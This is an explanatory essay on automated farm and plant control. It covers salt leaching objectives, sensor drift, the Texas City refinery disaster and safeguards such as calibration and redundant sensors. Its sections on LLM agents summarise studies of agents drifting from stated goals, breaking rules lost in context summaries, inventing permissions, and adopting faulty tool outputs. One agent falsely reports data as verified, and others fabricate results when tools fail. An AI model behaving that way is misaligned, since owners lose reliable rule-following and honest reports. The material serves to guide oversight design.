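In the maize field, €92 of leaching water prevents a rise of 1 dS/m, so any charge above €92 per dS/m makes leaching the better choice from the first season. The designer does not need a precise charge, because each dS/m above the threshold actually causes €240 of damage every season it stays in the soil.

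The objective has to penalize salt when it enters the soil, not when the yield falls. A policy that discounts the future as steeply as the greenhouse policy of van Laatum and colleagues would give almost no weight to a loss two years away.

A hard limit is easier to explain and to audit. The owner could require an average ECe of no more than 1.7 dS/m in the root zone at planting. But the controller cannot verify this from its own irrigation log. The FAO notes that growers can calculate how much leaching they need but can only estimate how much is taking place. It recommends taking soil samples from each quarter of the root depth and following the trend over several years, because single seasons vary a lot. A person should take those samples and enter the result.

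Limits also have to be compatible with each other. The previous section suggested a seasonal cap of 500 millimetres for a field that normally takes 450. If the soil needs 13 per cent leaching, the total rises to 519, so a sensible cap on over-watering would also block water the field needs to stay productive. A separate allowance for leaching solves this, but it should come with two checks that are not in the salt formula. The first is drainage, because leaching only works if the field drains. The FAO wants the water table at least two metres down, since a shallow one carries salt back up into the roots. The second is timing. Leaching also washes nitrate into the groundwater, so it should not follow soon after fertiliser.

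The owner also cannot copy the numbers from one crop to the next. Barley tolerates a salinity of 8 dS/m, while strawberries tolerate only 1 dS/m and lose about a third of their yield for each further dS/m. With the same water, barley needs less than 3 per cent leaching and strawberries need 25 per cent. If nobody yet knows the exact rotation for a new area, the FAO bases the leaching requirement on the most salt-sensitive crop suited to that area. If a controller takes over a field after a few years of barley, its objective must also cover the beans planned for next year.

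### How an LLM agent's goal can shift

An optimiser uses the same formula on day 200 as on day 1, but an LLM agent has no fixed formula. At each call, the model produces its next action from all the text in its context window, the limited amount it can take in at once. The goal is usually in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top. Readings, emails, earlier decisions and the model's own notes follow, and over a season these become many times longer than the instructions.

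Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how agents drift from a stated objective, in *Technical Report*. They put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each agent one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each simulated quarter, the agent received prices, news and messages, then bought or sold shares. Each share served one of the two goals, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was following. News articles and emails from stakeholders pushed the agent towards the other goal without ever instructing it to change.

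The drift score compares this with a run without pressure. If the agent put 80 per cent of its budget into the right shares without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum. A second score measures inaction, the failure to sell shares that no longer fit the goal.

When the system prompt only stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Arike and colleagues then added a few emphatic sentences, including "your one and only goal is to maximize profits". This simple change significantly reduced drift for every model and both goals.

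The stronger statement was not enough to prevent drift when the agent first had to pursue a temporary goal. In these runs, the agent had to make money until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right shares in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, and showed only slight drift through inaction. Across the models, failing to undo old positions was more common than buying the wrong shares. Temporary goals are routine on a farm. A grower who tells an agent to save gas until the cold spell is over expects it to raise the temperature again afterwards and reopen the screens it closed.

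Arike and colleagues looked for the cause by changing what filled the temporary phase. When they filled it with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main problem. When they filled it with examples of the agent answering in nonsense, the drift returned. This suggests that the models were continuing the pattern of behaviour in their own history, though most of the correlations behind that conclusion were not statistically significant. The experiment also put the agents under heavier pressure, and gave them a starker choice, than most real agents would face.

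### Drift inherited from another model

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored each agent on its current portfolio, so an agent could recover from a lapse. Over 30 quarters of pressure, all the newer models stayed at or very near zero drift. Only GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, drifted.

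They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and gave its history to the newer models, which continued for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder version with a 32-quarter temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 always returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares.

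The effect depends on the setting. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the agent sorted an emergency room queue, and most models recovered from the inherited history. They suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than running a portfolio with many tools. Running a greenhouse is closer to running the portfolio in that respect.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a farm agent that reads last year's logs will copy last year's mistakes. Menon and colleagues gave the newer models GPT-4o mini's decisions as if they were the models' own earlier turns in the conversation. A model may be less influenced by old irrigation records that it looks up in a file. But owners do replace one model with another mid-season, and many systems pass the old history to the replacement unchanged, which is close to what Menon and colleagues tested. Owners can easily avoid this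 by starting the new model from the goal and the current measurements instead of the old conversation.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives a much larger figure, a 42 per cent fall in task success, from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent, for groups of agents that have drifted. This is a projection from simulated workflows whose agents followed assumed behaviour, not an observation of real agents over months, so it shows how bad drift could be if the assumptions held.

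### Rules that summaries lose or invent

No one seems to have published a rerun of the trading test on models released in 2026, but several studies have tested newer models on a related weakness. When an agent's history no longer fits its context window, the software has a model summarise it, deletes the original and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. The agent that ran the tomato plant in Boise did something similar at the end of every cycle.

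In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven recent models a standing rule, such as never sending email outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model complied with the request while the rule was still in its context. After the context had been compacted into a summary once, the models complied in 30 per cent of cases. The rate was 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 and zero for GLM-5.1. In a follow-up, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 per cent of cases when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was put back. Violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it.

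Violations of ordinary company rules rose by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not destroying a production database, rose by only 6, because the models tend to refuse such actions anyway. Nearly all of a farm's rules are like the company rules, so no model learns in training that the east block needs a flush in November or that the neighbour has the canal on Sundays. Chen's summaries were deliberately short, which made the loss worse than it would be with longer summaries.

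Longer and more realistic tasks show the same pattern. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two other models on research and programming tasks that take hours. One of the programming tests has three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary was missing one of them and the tenth was missing two. In records of real programming sessions, summaries left out instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

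Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same no matter how often the software compacted their history. They could reread their files to check their progress, but the rules existed only in the conversation, where compaction could remove them. Judging a farm agent by its results is therefore risky, because the yield and the water bill may look normal for a whole season after the agent has lost the instruction to leach salt from the soil.

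Summaries can also add rules. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared the handover notes of two small open models on synthetic office tasks with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. Between 1.2 and 2.4 per cent of the notes contained a false restriction, and between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent contained a false permission. In one case an approver had withdrawn approval for a change, but the note still described the change as conditionally approved. Replacing the false permissions with neutral text reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu made the first comparison after seeing the data, so it needs confirmation. Chu's pre-planned test found no significant effect of false restrictions on what the agent did next.

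These rates are low for a single note, but the risk accumulates over a season. If a farm agent wrote a summary every night and invented permissions at the rates Chu found, the chance of at least one invented permission in 180 nights would be about one in six at the lower rate and nine in ten at the higher. Larger models may do better. But Chu recounts that OpenAI has described summaries from its own training runs in which a model had written itself instructions, and in one case its successor obeyed restrictions that the predecessor had made up.

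### Changed goals, unclear instructions or incompetence

Researchers disagree about what these experiments show. An agent that buys the wrong shares may have adopted a different goal, may have misunderstood an ambiguous one, or may know the goal but be bad at reaching it. The behaviour can look the same in all three cases, and Arike and colleagues say they make no claims about what goes on inside the models.

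The best evidence that the agents' goals changed is how they answered when Arike and colleagues asked them to state their goal at the end of a run. GPT-4o mini usually named the wrong goal or something close to it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. If the goals did change, the remedy is to remove the history that changed them or to choose a model that resists its influence. Longer instructions would only add to a context that the agent has stopped following.

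Other results suggest that the wording of the prompt is the problem. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini drifted under one system prompt and recovered perfectly under another, which spelled out that the budget included shares it already held. In the transcripts, the agents professed the right goal throughout. Menon and colleagues leave open whether the agents were honestly unsure or had read the ambiguity in the way that suited their existing preferences. Chu reports a similar gain. After Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" with one explaining where such requirements come from, invented restrictions in a new set of tasks fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent. If wording is the cause, the remedy is careful drafting, which takes an afternoon.

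Incompetence explains a good deal of the rest. The models that left the old shares unsold had recognised the right goal but failed to act on it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered, and these breakdowns did not clearly coincide with a full context window. An agent that fails this way needs shorter tasks, better tools or a smaller job, and clearer goals will not help it much.

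*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as a temporary subgoal crowding out the overall goal, as when an agent keeps searching for a fact it has already found. The paper's remedy is a second model that watches the agent and intervenes. After special training, this supervisor raised scores on search tasks by 6.66 points. An untrained supervisor added only 1.84 points, and it made results worse in a team of five agents. A grower who just asks one chatbot to watch another would therefore probably get little protection.

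An owner can find out which explanation fits a particular case. Chu restored the situation at a given moment and ran the agent again with one thing changed. An owner can't rerun a growing season, but one who has kept the inputs to a decision can give them to the model again without connecting it to the valves. Suppose the agent has been cutting the leaching water. Giving a fresh copy of the model the same goal and measurements but none of the history shows whether the history caused the cuts. If the fresh copy makes the same choice, the next test is a more explicit goal. If that doesn't help, the agent probably can't do the job, and an ordinary optimiser should calculate the amount of water instead. Each version needs several runs, because the same input can produce different answers.

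### Retraining on the controller's own data

Many suppliers offer to retrain a controller each season on the farm's latest records. From the first season onwards, the controller has chosen the settings in those records, so they contain little about the settings it avoided.

Suppose growers on a group of fields used to apply between 400 and 600 millimetres of water. A model trained on their records can estimate fairly well how yield responds to water. It recommends 450, and the controller then keeps every field between 440 and 460. The following year's records span 20 millimetres instead of 200. With the same number of fields, an estimate of the response from the new records alone is ten times as uncertain, and matching the earlier precision would take a hundred times as many fields. If 450 was too low, it would be hard to tell from the new data.

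The digital twin in the Bleiswijk cucumber trial got into this position without any retraining, when its sparing use of the lamps seemed to confirm its low estimate of the value of light. Retraining a system on the twin's records alone would have reinforced the same estimate.

The records can also be misleading. A good controller waters more in a heatwave, but the heat still reduces the yield, so the log shows heavy watering alongside poor harvests. A model that does not properly account for the heat will learn that water harms the crop, and its next version will water less during a heatwave.

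Drift is harder to notice when the limits also come from the data. Suppose a designer requires the controller to keep the average night temperature within half a degree of last season's. If the controller always runs at the lower limit to save gas, the average falls by half a degree each season, and the limit falls with it. After six seasons the greenhouse is three degrees colder at night, even though the controller followed the rule every season.

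How large these effects are on working farms is an open question, and it would take trials over several seasons to answer it. The precautions are cheap enough not to wait for them:

- Keep the records from before the controller took over, and include them in every retraining.
- Tie limits to a fixed reference that a person has chosen, and never to last year's output.
- Vary the settings on purpose on a small part of the farm, for instance 15 per cent more and less water on a few rows, so that the data still show what the alternatives would do.
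- Before a new version takes over, run it and the old one on the same saved situations, and have someone explain the differences.

Deliberately varying the settings loses some yield on the rows where it is done, so a supplier paid by results will be tempted to leave it out. It is also unsuitable where a wrong setting could hurt people or animals.

### Keeping the goal fixed from one cycle to the next

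The experiments above support storing an LLM agent's goal in a version-controlled file that the agent cannot edit, and having the software load that file into the system prompt at the start of each cycle. The file should record the date and author of every change. Chen found that compaction did not increase violations when the rules were in a protected system message, but raised them by 50 percentage points when the rules came as a user's instruction and by 45 when they were in the agent's memory. Re-inserting the rule after every compaction also brought violations back to zero, and added only about 47 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

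Reloading a goal does not guarantee that the agent follows it. When Menon and colleagues changed the system prompt halfway through a run but left the history in place, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued to pursue the old goal. A change of goal should therefore come with a fresh context that includes the new instructions and the current state of the crop, but not months of the agent's own decisions under the old instructions.

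The file should cover what is already in place as well as new actions, because the most common failure in the trading tests was leaving old positions unchanged. "Keep the night temperature at 18 °C" is weaker than "Keep the night temperature at 18 °C, and reverse any earlier setting that prevents this." Temporary instructions need an end date, and the software should delete them on that date rather than relying on the agent to switch back.

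Summaries need checking against the raw records. The simplest way to reduce errors is to have software fill in the planting date, the water applied so far and the latest soil salinity straight from the database. This would have helped the corn-growing agent Farmer Fred, whose log contradicted itself about the length of a delay. Permissions should come from a list that people maintain. The agent's notes can then be limited to observations, such as yellow leaves in the third row, and any permission that appears in them is suspect. Searching free text for such permissions with fixed rules works poorly. Chu's program flagged 289 apparent false permissions in the main sets of notes, and closer reading confirmed only 39.

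The last protection is for the owner to limit how fast setpoints may move. This works for every kind of controller, even if the goal has already drifted. A limit on each step is not enough, because the 10 per cent limit on each five-minute step in van Laatum and colleagues' greenhouse spares the equipment but still allows the full range in 50 minutes. For slow drift, the limit has to match how often people check the settings. If the crop can tolerate being one degree off for a while and the grower reviews the settings every two weeks, the setpoint should move by no more than half a degree a week. That could still add up to 13 degrees in half a year, so the controller also needs a fixed band that it cannot leave without approval.

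These limits should apply to the controller's setpoint, not to the valves and vents. On a night of sudden frost, the heating has to go from a fifth of its power to full power in minutes, and a rule meant to stop slow drift must not prevent this.

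## Making sure the controller reads the process correctly

A limit on the setpoint protects a crop only if the measurement is right. If the sensor reads two degrees too high, a grower who fixes the night temperature at 18 °C for the whole season will have a greenhouse at 16 °C. A person walking through would probably feel the cold, but the control screen would show 18 °C.

*Development of FDD-ON* (2026), which sets out a vocabulary of faults in ventilation systems, distinguishes three sensor faults. A biased sensor is off by a constant amount, a drifting sensor's readings move gradually away from the true value, and a frozen sensor repeats the same value while the process changes. A controller can also misread a process even when every sensor works.

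| Source of the error | Example |
|---|---|
| Bias | A thermometer has read 2 °C too high since the day it went in |
| Drift | The electrodes of a soil probe slowly corrode |
| Frozen value | A faulty radio link keeps resending last night's humidity |
| Fouling | Dried milk builds up on a humidity sensor |
| Bad placement | A soil probe sits directly under a dripper and measures the wettest spot in the row |
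| Wrong unit or time stamp | A moisture of 0.25 arrives as 25, or the software reads a forecast in universal time as local time |
| Stale model | A dryer model dates from before the fan wore out |
| Wrong interpretation | An LLM takes a soil tension of 60 kilopascals for wet soil, when high tension means dry |

A wrong unit is usually obvious at once because the number is off by a large factor. The control loop itself makes drift much harder to see.

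### Why feedback hides a drifting sensor

Let x be the true value, b the sensor's error and y the reading, so that y = x + b. The controller receives only y, and it adjusts the process until y equals the setpoint r. The true value then settles at

x = r − b

Suppose a sensor starts out accurate, then reads too high by a small additional amount k every week. If the reading stays at r, the trend chart shows a flat line, but the true value after t weeks is r − kt.

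Without a controller, the same drift would be visible because the reading would rise while the process stayed constant. A controller holds the reading steady by changing the process, so the drift no longer shows on the chart. This happens whether the controller is a thermostat, an optimiser or an LLM agent, and the more closely it follows its setpoint, the better it hides the drift.

Changes in some processes show up in their energy use. If it is 6 °C outside and the greenhouse drops from 18 to 16 °C, the heating has to maintain a difference of 10 degrees instead of 12, and gas use falls by about a sixth, which an owner could easily mistake for good control.

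Drift in a soil moisture probe is very hard to notice. If a probe's reading drifts upward by 0.001 m³/m³ (volume of water per volume of soil) each week, it will be 0.02 m³/m³ too high after 20 weeks. Over a root zone 0.6 metres deep, the probe would overstate the water in the soil by 0.02 × 600 millimetres, or 12 millimetres.

A typical loam holds about 90 millimetres of usable water in that depth, and many crops begin to suffer once they have used half of it. If the controller waters when the reading shows that 35 millimetres have gone, it has a margin of 10 millimetres. By week 20, the crop has actually used 47 millimetres before each watering, so it runs short at the end of every cycle. A sandy soil may hold only half as much water, so an error of 12 millimetres would be more than half of what the crop can use before it suffers.

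The water meter barely registers this. If the crop keeps using water at its normal rate, the soil ends up 12 millimetres drier because the controller has applied 12 millimetres less over 20 weeks, or 0.6 millimetres a week. The total shortfall is less than 3 per cent of the season's 450 millimetres, and a few cloudy weeks would change the total by more.

### How good field probes are

The drift rate in this example is an assumption, because published drift rates for probes in working fields are much scarcer than accuracy figures. The accuracy figures do show that an error of 0.02 is not unusual. In *A LoRaWAN-Enabled Capacitive Sensor Network for Soil Moisture and Groundwater Monitoring*, the probes read on average 0.003 to 0.007 m³/m³ higher than a commercial reference instrument, depending on depth. *IoT-Based Precision Irrigation System Featuring Multi-Sensor Monitoring and Scheduled Automated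 Water-Control Gates*, a test in rice, reports a root-mean-square error of 0.027 and a mean bias of 0.01, apparently in the same unit.

With that much scatter, a single soil sample is not enough to detect an offset of 0.02. If the errors are independent, averaging about eight samples reduces the uncertainty to half the offset.

Field conditions add errors that laboratory tests miss. *Field Performance and Calibration Strategies for Low-Cost Capacitive Soil Moisture Sensors* reports that cheap probes were accurate in the laboratory, but their errors grew substantially when the researchers applied the laboratory calibration in the field. Adjusting each probe to one field measurement recovered much of the accuracy with little effort. Even then, the probes were suitable mainly for non-saline soils with moisture below about 0.25 to 0.30 m³/m³.

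Salt affects these probes because they sense the soil's electrical properties at fairly low frequencies, from 10 to several hundred megahertz. According to *An Investigation of the Accuracy of EC5 and 5TE Capacitance Sensors*, this makes them more sensitive to soil conditions than time-domain reflectometry, a more expensive method that works at about 1 gigahertz. Salt usually makes a low-frequency probe read too high. In the maize field of the previous section, the bad objective and the bad reading would reinforce each other. As salt builds up, the soil appears wetter, the controller waters less, less salt washes out, and the reading rises further.

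### When sensor errors do little harm

Some sensor errors have little effect on results. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated the ventilation of 20 building zones over 30 days. Two controllers each increased the airflow at 1,000 parts per million of CO2, but one used a drifting sensor and the other used the true CO2 level. They disagreed on 2.59 per cent of decisions with ordinary drift and on 7.00 per cent with eight times as much drift. Air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed in either case.

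This result is reassuring for ventilation, but the drift in the simulation was as likely to go down as up, so unnecessary airflow at some times made up for missing airflow at others and the averages barely changed. A corroding probe or a fouled humidity sensor can err in the same direction for months, and Saad Saoud warns that a persistent bias may do more damage. The simulated air also adjusted with a time constant of 45 minutes, so no mistake affected it for long, whereas a crop that has gone short of water for six weeks takes longer to recover.

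### Lettuces with plenty of water on paper

*The Salad Days of AI* (Spice, 2020) describes a course at Carnegie Mellon University in which students wrote programs to grow lettuces and radishes in small automated greenhouses. The students worked in teams of three and never saw or touched their plants. Their programs ran for two weeks at a time and controlled the lamps, water and fans using sensor readings.

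Every team had trouble with faulty soil moisture sensors, and some plants didn't get the water they needed. During the second growing period, the sensors showed plenty of moisture, although most teams had never watered. Stephanie Rosenthal, one of the two teachers, pointed out that after a week the plants probably needed water. The teachers allowed a one-time adjustment so that the plants would not all die.

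Nothing in the readings would have prompted that adjustment. Rosenthal knew how long it had been since the last watering and that lettuces use up water. One remedy from the course applies this knowledge as a rule that sets a maximum number of days between waterings. The rule is crude because it doesn't account for whether the last watering was enough, but it doesn't use a moisture sensor, so it still works when the sensor is broken. The teams did well overall, and Spice gives no figures for the sensor errors, so the course illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it.

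### The tower at Texas City

The same kind of mistake has killed people in a plant that used no AI. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while letting almost none out. The liquid overflowed, formed a vapour cloud and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

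The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) gives both the reading on the operator's screen and the true level of liquid in the tower, which the board worked out later.

| Time | Reading | Level according to the reading | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
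| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

At 1:04 p.m., 16 minutes before the explosion, the instrument put the level at 7.9 feet when it was really 158.

The instrument covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. It weighed a solid body hanging in the liquid, and the body becomes lighter as the liquid rises around it. Once the liquid covers the body, the reading depends only on the liquid's density. Tests after the accident showed that the covered instrument would read 100 per cent in a liquid with 0.705 times the density of water. As the tower filled, the liquid warmed and became less dense, so the reading fell. By the time the tower overflowed, the liquid at the bottom was at about 150 °C with a relative density of about 0.55, and the screen showed 78 per cent (0.55 divided by 0.705).

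Technicians had calibrated the instrument for the wrong liquid. Its data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process, and technicians did not normally receive the data sheets. Operators had reported before the restart that the instrument was inaccurate, but supervisors put off the repair to keep to the schedule.

The people on duty had several chances to notice the contradiction. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed, so the falling reading looked normal. A separate alarm should have sounded at about the same height, and he took its silence as confirmation of the reading, but the alarm was broken. It had also stayed silent during the night, when the level first rose past it, and nobody had noticed. Staff could have checked the level by eye through a sight glass on the tower, but the glass had been too dirty to read for years.

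The flow meters offered the best chance. At 10:10 a.m. they showed 20,000 barrels a day going into the tower and 4,100 coming out. The second figure was wrong too, as probably nothing was coming out. Even so, the two readings meant that liquid was accumulating at 15,900 barrels a day, or almost 2,000 barrels in three hours. But the readings were on different screens, and the control system did not calculate the difference. The operator was running three units and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. Software could have done the subtraction every minute without getting tired, but only if somebody had programmed it to.

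### Models that go out of date

Many processing plants rely on soft sensors, models that estimate something hard to measure, such as the moisture of milk powder, from easier readings such as temperature and airflow. The estimate is right only while the relationship between those readings and the estimated quantity holds. A worn fan changes that relationship in a dryer, and a new cultivar with larger leaves changes it in a greenhouse. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (2020) lists ageing equipment and sensors, along with changes in the data themselves, among the reasons models get worse. A survey of Japanese industry cited in *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) found that the most pressing problem with soft sensors was maintenance, not accuracy.

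Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied how models age. They used 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, all without abrupt changes. They trained four common types of model on one year of data and tested them on later periods, repeating this from thousands of random starting dates. They measured ageing by dividing a model's mean squared error on the later data by its error when it was new.

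Of the 128 combinations of model and data, 91 per cent got worse with age. Some declined gradually, but others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one set of data, a neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. In other cases the typical error stayed low but the spread grew, so a growing number of bad predictions didn't show up in the average.

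None of these data came from farms or process plants, and the 91 per cent includes mild declines. Even so, the abrupt failures show that a good first year is not enough reason to trust a model. Vela and colleagues also found that changes in the incoming data did not reliably predict which models would fail. The plant therefore has to keep comparing the estimates with real measurements, which for a powder dryer means sending samples to the laboratory for as long as the soft sensor is in use.

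### LLM agents with bad data

An LLM agent could in principle notice that two readings contradict each other, which the operator at Texas City did not do. Tests on physical sensors are rare, but several groups have tampered with the software tools that agents call. A farm agent normally gets its sensor readings through such tools.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models by giving them plausible but wrong results from a web search, a second LLM and a program that runs code. On average, the agents adopted the wrong result more than a third of the time with each tool, and 68.0 per cent of the time with web search. The wrong results often replaced correct answers that the agents gave without a tool. Some agents questioned the result in their reasoning or even wrote down the right answer. Prompting the agents to verify results reduced the problem with all three tools.

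Two other studies suggest that a capable model is not a sufficient safeguard. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents that received persistently misleading feedback could do worse than the same agents with no feedback. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents that could consult a separate neural network adopted its output wholesale, and the stronger LLMs did so more completely. If the same holds for a stale soft sensor, a stronger agent will not correct the sensor's mistakes and might be less likely to question them.

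Agents can also misinterpret data that contain all the evidence they need. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes location records that put a pedestrian in two places about 7 kilometres apart within 10 minutes, which implies a speed of about 42 kilometres an hour. Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that did not check distances, then reported that the timestamps were verified. A line of ordinary code would have flagged the speed.

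How a tool fails also affects the agent's response. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports an experiment with eight tools and nine kinds of fault. Between 6 and 26 per cent of the faulted runs ended with the agent confidently making something up, and the figure reached 38 per cent when the tool returned partial data. When the tool refused the request outright, the agents tended to report the failure honestly. On a farm, then, if half the probes in a block stop responding, the software should send the agent an error message instead of the readings from the other half.

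*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five models in a grid game where squares were sometimes misread, moves sometimes failed and conditions changed partway through. No model succeeded in more than half of the games on the smallest grid, and the best succeeded in 38 per cent on the largest. All the disturbances acted at once, so the results don't show how much misreading contributed to the failures. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), agents solved a mechanical puzzle best with a moderate amount of noise in their observations, probably because wrong observations broke them out of repetitive loops. The paper cautions against interpreting this as better reasoning.

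The test closest to a real plant produced one of the weakest results. Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, asked language models to find faults in hourly data from a simulated cooling system. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, caught 99 per cent of the faulty hours, but only 73 per cent of its alarms and 73 per cent of its overall judgements were correct. These figures imply that about 72 per cent of the hours were faulty and that the model raised the alarm in roughly nine out of ten healthy hours. A program that always reported a fault would have done about as well. Newer and larger models may do much better, but ordinary code can run the checks described below more cheaply and give the same answer every time.

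### Calibration and second sensors

The first check is regular calibration, and the drift rate determines how often. If the process can tolerate an error E, the calibration itself is uncertain by c, and the sensor drifts by k a week, the longest safe interval is

T = (E − c) / k

For a soil probe with E = 0.015, c = 0.005 and k = 0.001, T is 10 weeks. The technician should write down the reading before correcting it, because the size of the correction is the only direct measurement of k.

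Calibration misses whatever happens between visits, and it repeats any mistake in the reference, as happened at Texas City. It also misses faults in parts that the test bypasses. Another level alarm at Texas City was on the drum that received the overflow. Technicians tested it every six months by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The float had a hole and had probably filled with liquid before the accident, but the rod lifted it anyway, so the alarm passed the test.

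A better test is to expose the whole instrument to a known physical condition, such as a bath of melting ice for a thermometer. Operators can check a soil probe a day or two after a thorough watering, when a freely draining soil settles at about the same moisture each time. If the probe settles at a higher reading every month, either it has drifted or salt is building up, and both need attention.

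Between calibrations, a second sensor gives warning only of errors that the two sensors do not share. Suppose three identical probes each have an individual error of about 0.01, and salt raises all three readings by 0.02. Averaging the readings reduces the individual error to about 0.006 but leaves the shared error at 0.02. Because the probes agree closely, the wrong value is more convincing. *A Trust-Boundary Reference Architecture for Secure Cyber-Physical Agriculture* attributes the drift of capacitive probes to corroding electrodes and to changes in conductivity after fertiliser is added to the water. Identical probes in the same bed are exposed to both.

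Sensors that work on different principles are less likely to drift together. A tensiometer measures how strongly the soil holds its water, while a scale under a rockwool slab weighs the slab and the water in it. Combining sensor types doesn't help if all the sensors are in the same unrepresentative spot. Domínguez-Niño, Oliver-Manera and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of the Variability in Soil Moisture Measurements by Capacitance Sensors*, note that probes that are accurate in the laboratory tend to disagree widely in the field, especially under drip irrigation. The grower then has to work out whether two probes disagree because one is faulty or because the soil is wetter in one place.

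A controller with three sensors can use the middle reading, which stays reasonable however badly one sensor fails. With only two, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. Using the middle reading doesn't work when two sensors fail in the same way. It can also reject a correct reading, such as one from a probe below a blocked dripper, where the plants really are dry. The software should therefore log every reading that is rejected because it disagrees with the other two, and somebody should inspect any sensor that this keeps happening to.

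### Plausibility and inference

Plausibility limits catch cruder errors, including most wrong units, loose wires, late data and frozen sensors. The software can reject a reading that is outside the possible range, changes faster than the process can, is too old, or has not changed at all for hours. The last check needs care in a closed loop, because good control also keeps readings steady. It should test for the small fluctuations that any working sensor shows, or for a change in the reading when the controller opens a valve.

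These rules don't catch slow drift. In Saad Saoud's simulation, rejecting CO2 readings outside the range of 380 to 5,000 parts per million, or more than 800 away from the previous one, made essentially no difference to how often the controller chose wrongly. Using the median of the last three readings, which removes noise but doesn't correct drift, raised the share of wrong decisions from 2.59 to 6.31 per cent because it delayed the controller's response by about half an hour.

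The only way to detect drift is to compare the reading with something that does not depend on the sensor. The software can calculate the expected value from other measurements, as the flow meters at Texas City would have allowed. In a field, it can add irrigation and rain to last week's soil moisture and subtract what the crop used and what drained away. This would expose a probe that reports plenty of water when nobody has watered for a week, but not the slowly drifting probe in the earlier example. If the crop uses 30 millimetres a week and the estimate of that use is 10 per cent off, the error is 3 millimetres, five times the weekly drift of 0.6 millimetres.

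More elaborate models have the same limitation. The heating and cooling model in *Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025) can reliably reveal a degraded temperature sensor only when the noise exceeds ±2 °C. The paper gives a greenhouse as an example of a building where a few hours at the wrong temperature can severely affect the yield. Charts that add up small differences over many weeks can reveal smaller errors, as a later section explains.

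Retraining can also make the comparison useless. If a supplier updates the model every month with data from the drifting sensor, the prediction drifts along with the reading and the difference between them stays near zero. The owner should keep one version of the model that nobody updates until the sensor has been recalibrated.

### When the value is unknown

A check is useful only if the controller does something different when a reading fails it. Many systems fill a gap with the last good value, or even with zero, and carry on. It is safer if the software gives every reading a status, such as good, suspect or unknown, and the owner decides in advance what the controller does in each case. The trust-boundary architecture for irrigation has this kind of status and compares each device with its neighbours. A device that becomes suspect more and more often while the others do not probably needs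 maintenance.

If a soil probe's reading is suspect, the controller might keep watering within narrower limits and ask someone to take a soil sample. If the soil moisture is unknown, it can return to a fixed schedule based on the weather. The cautious response depends on the process. When the controller is in doubt, it should water lettuces grown in rockwool, whereas a dairy that doubts its humidity sensor should hold back the powder until the laboratory has tested it. The fallback also needs a time limit, since a schedule that is safe for a week may not be safe for a month.

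With an LLM agent, the software should set each reading's status, and the agent should not be able to change it. The prompt should then include "soil moisture unknown since Tuesday" without Tuesday's number, which the agent might otherwise use.

Marking readings as unknown does not help when every check misses the error. For example, if salt shifts all the probes in a field by the same amount, they will all be marked as good. So where a wrong reading could injure people or kill animals, the plant also needs a safety trip that works independently of the controller and its sensors.

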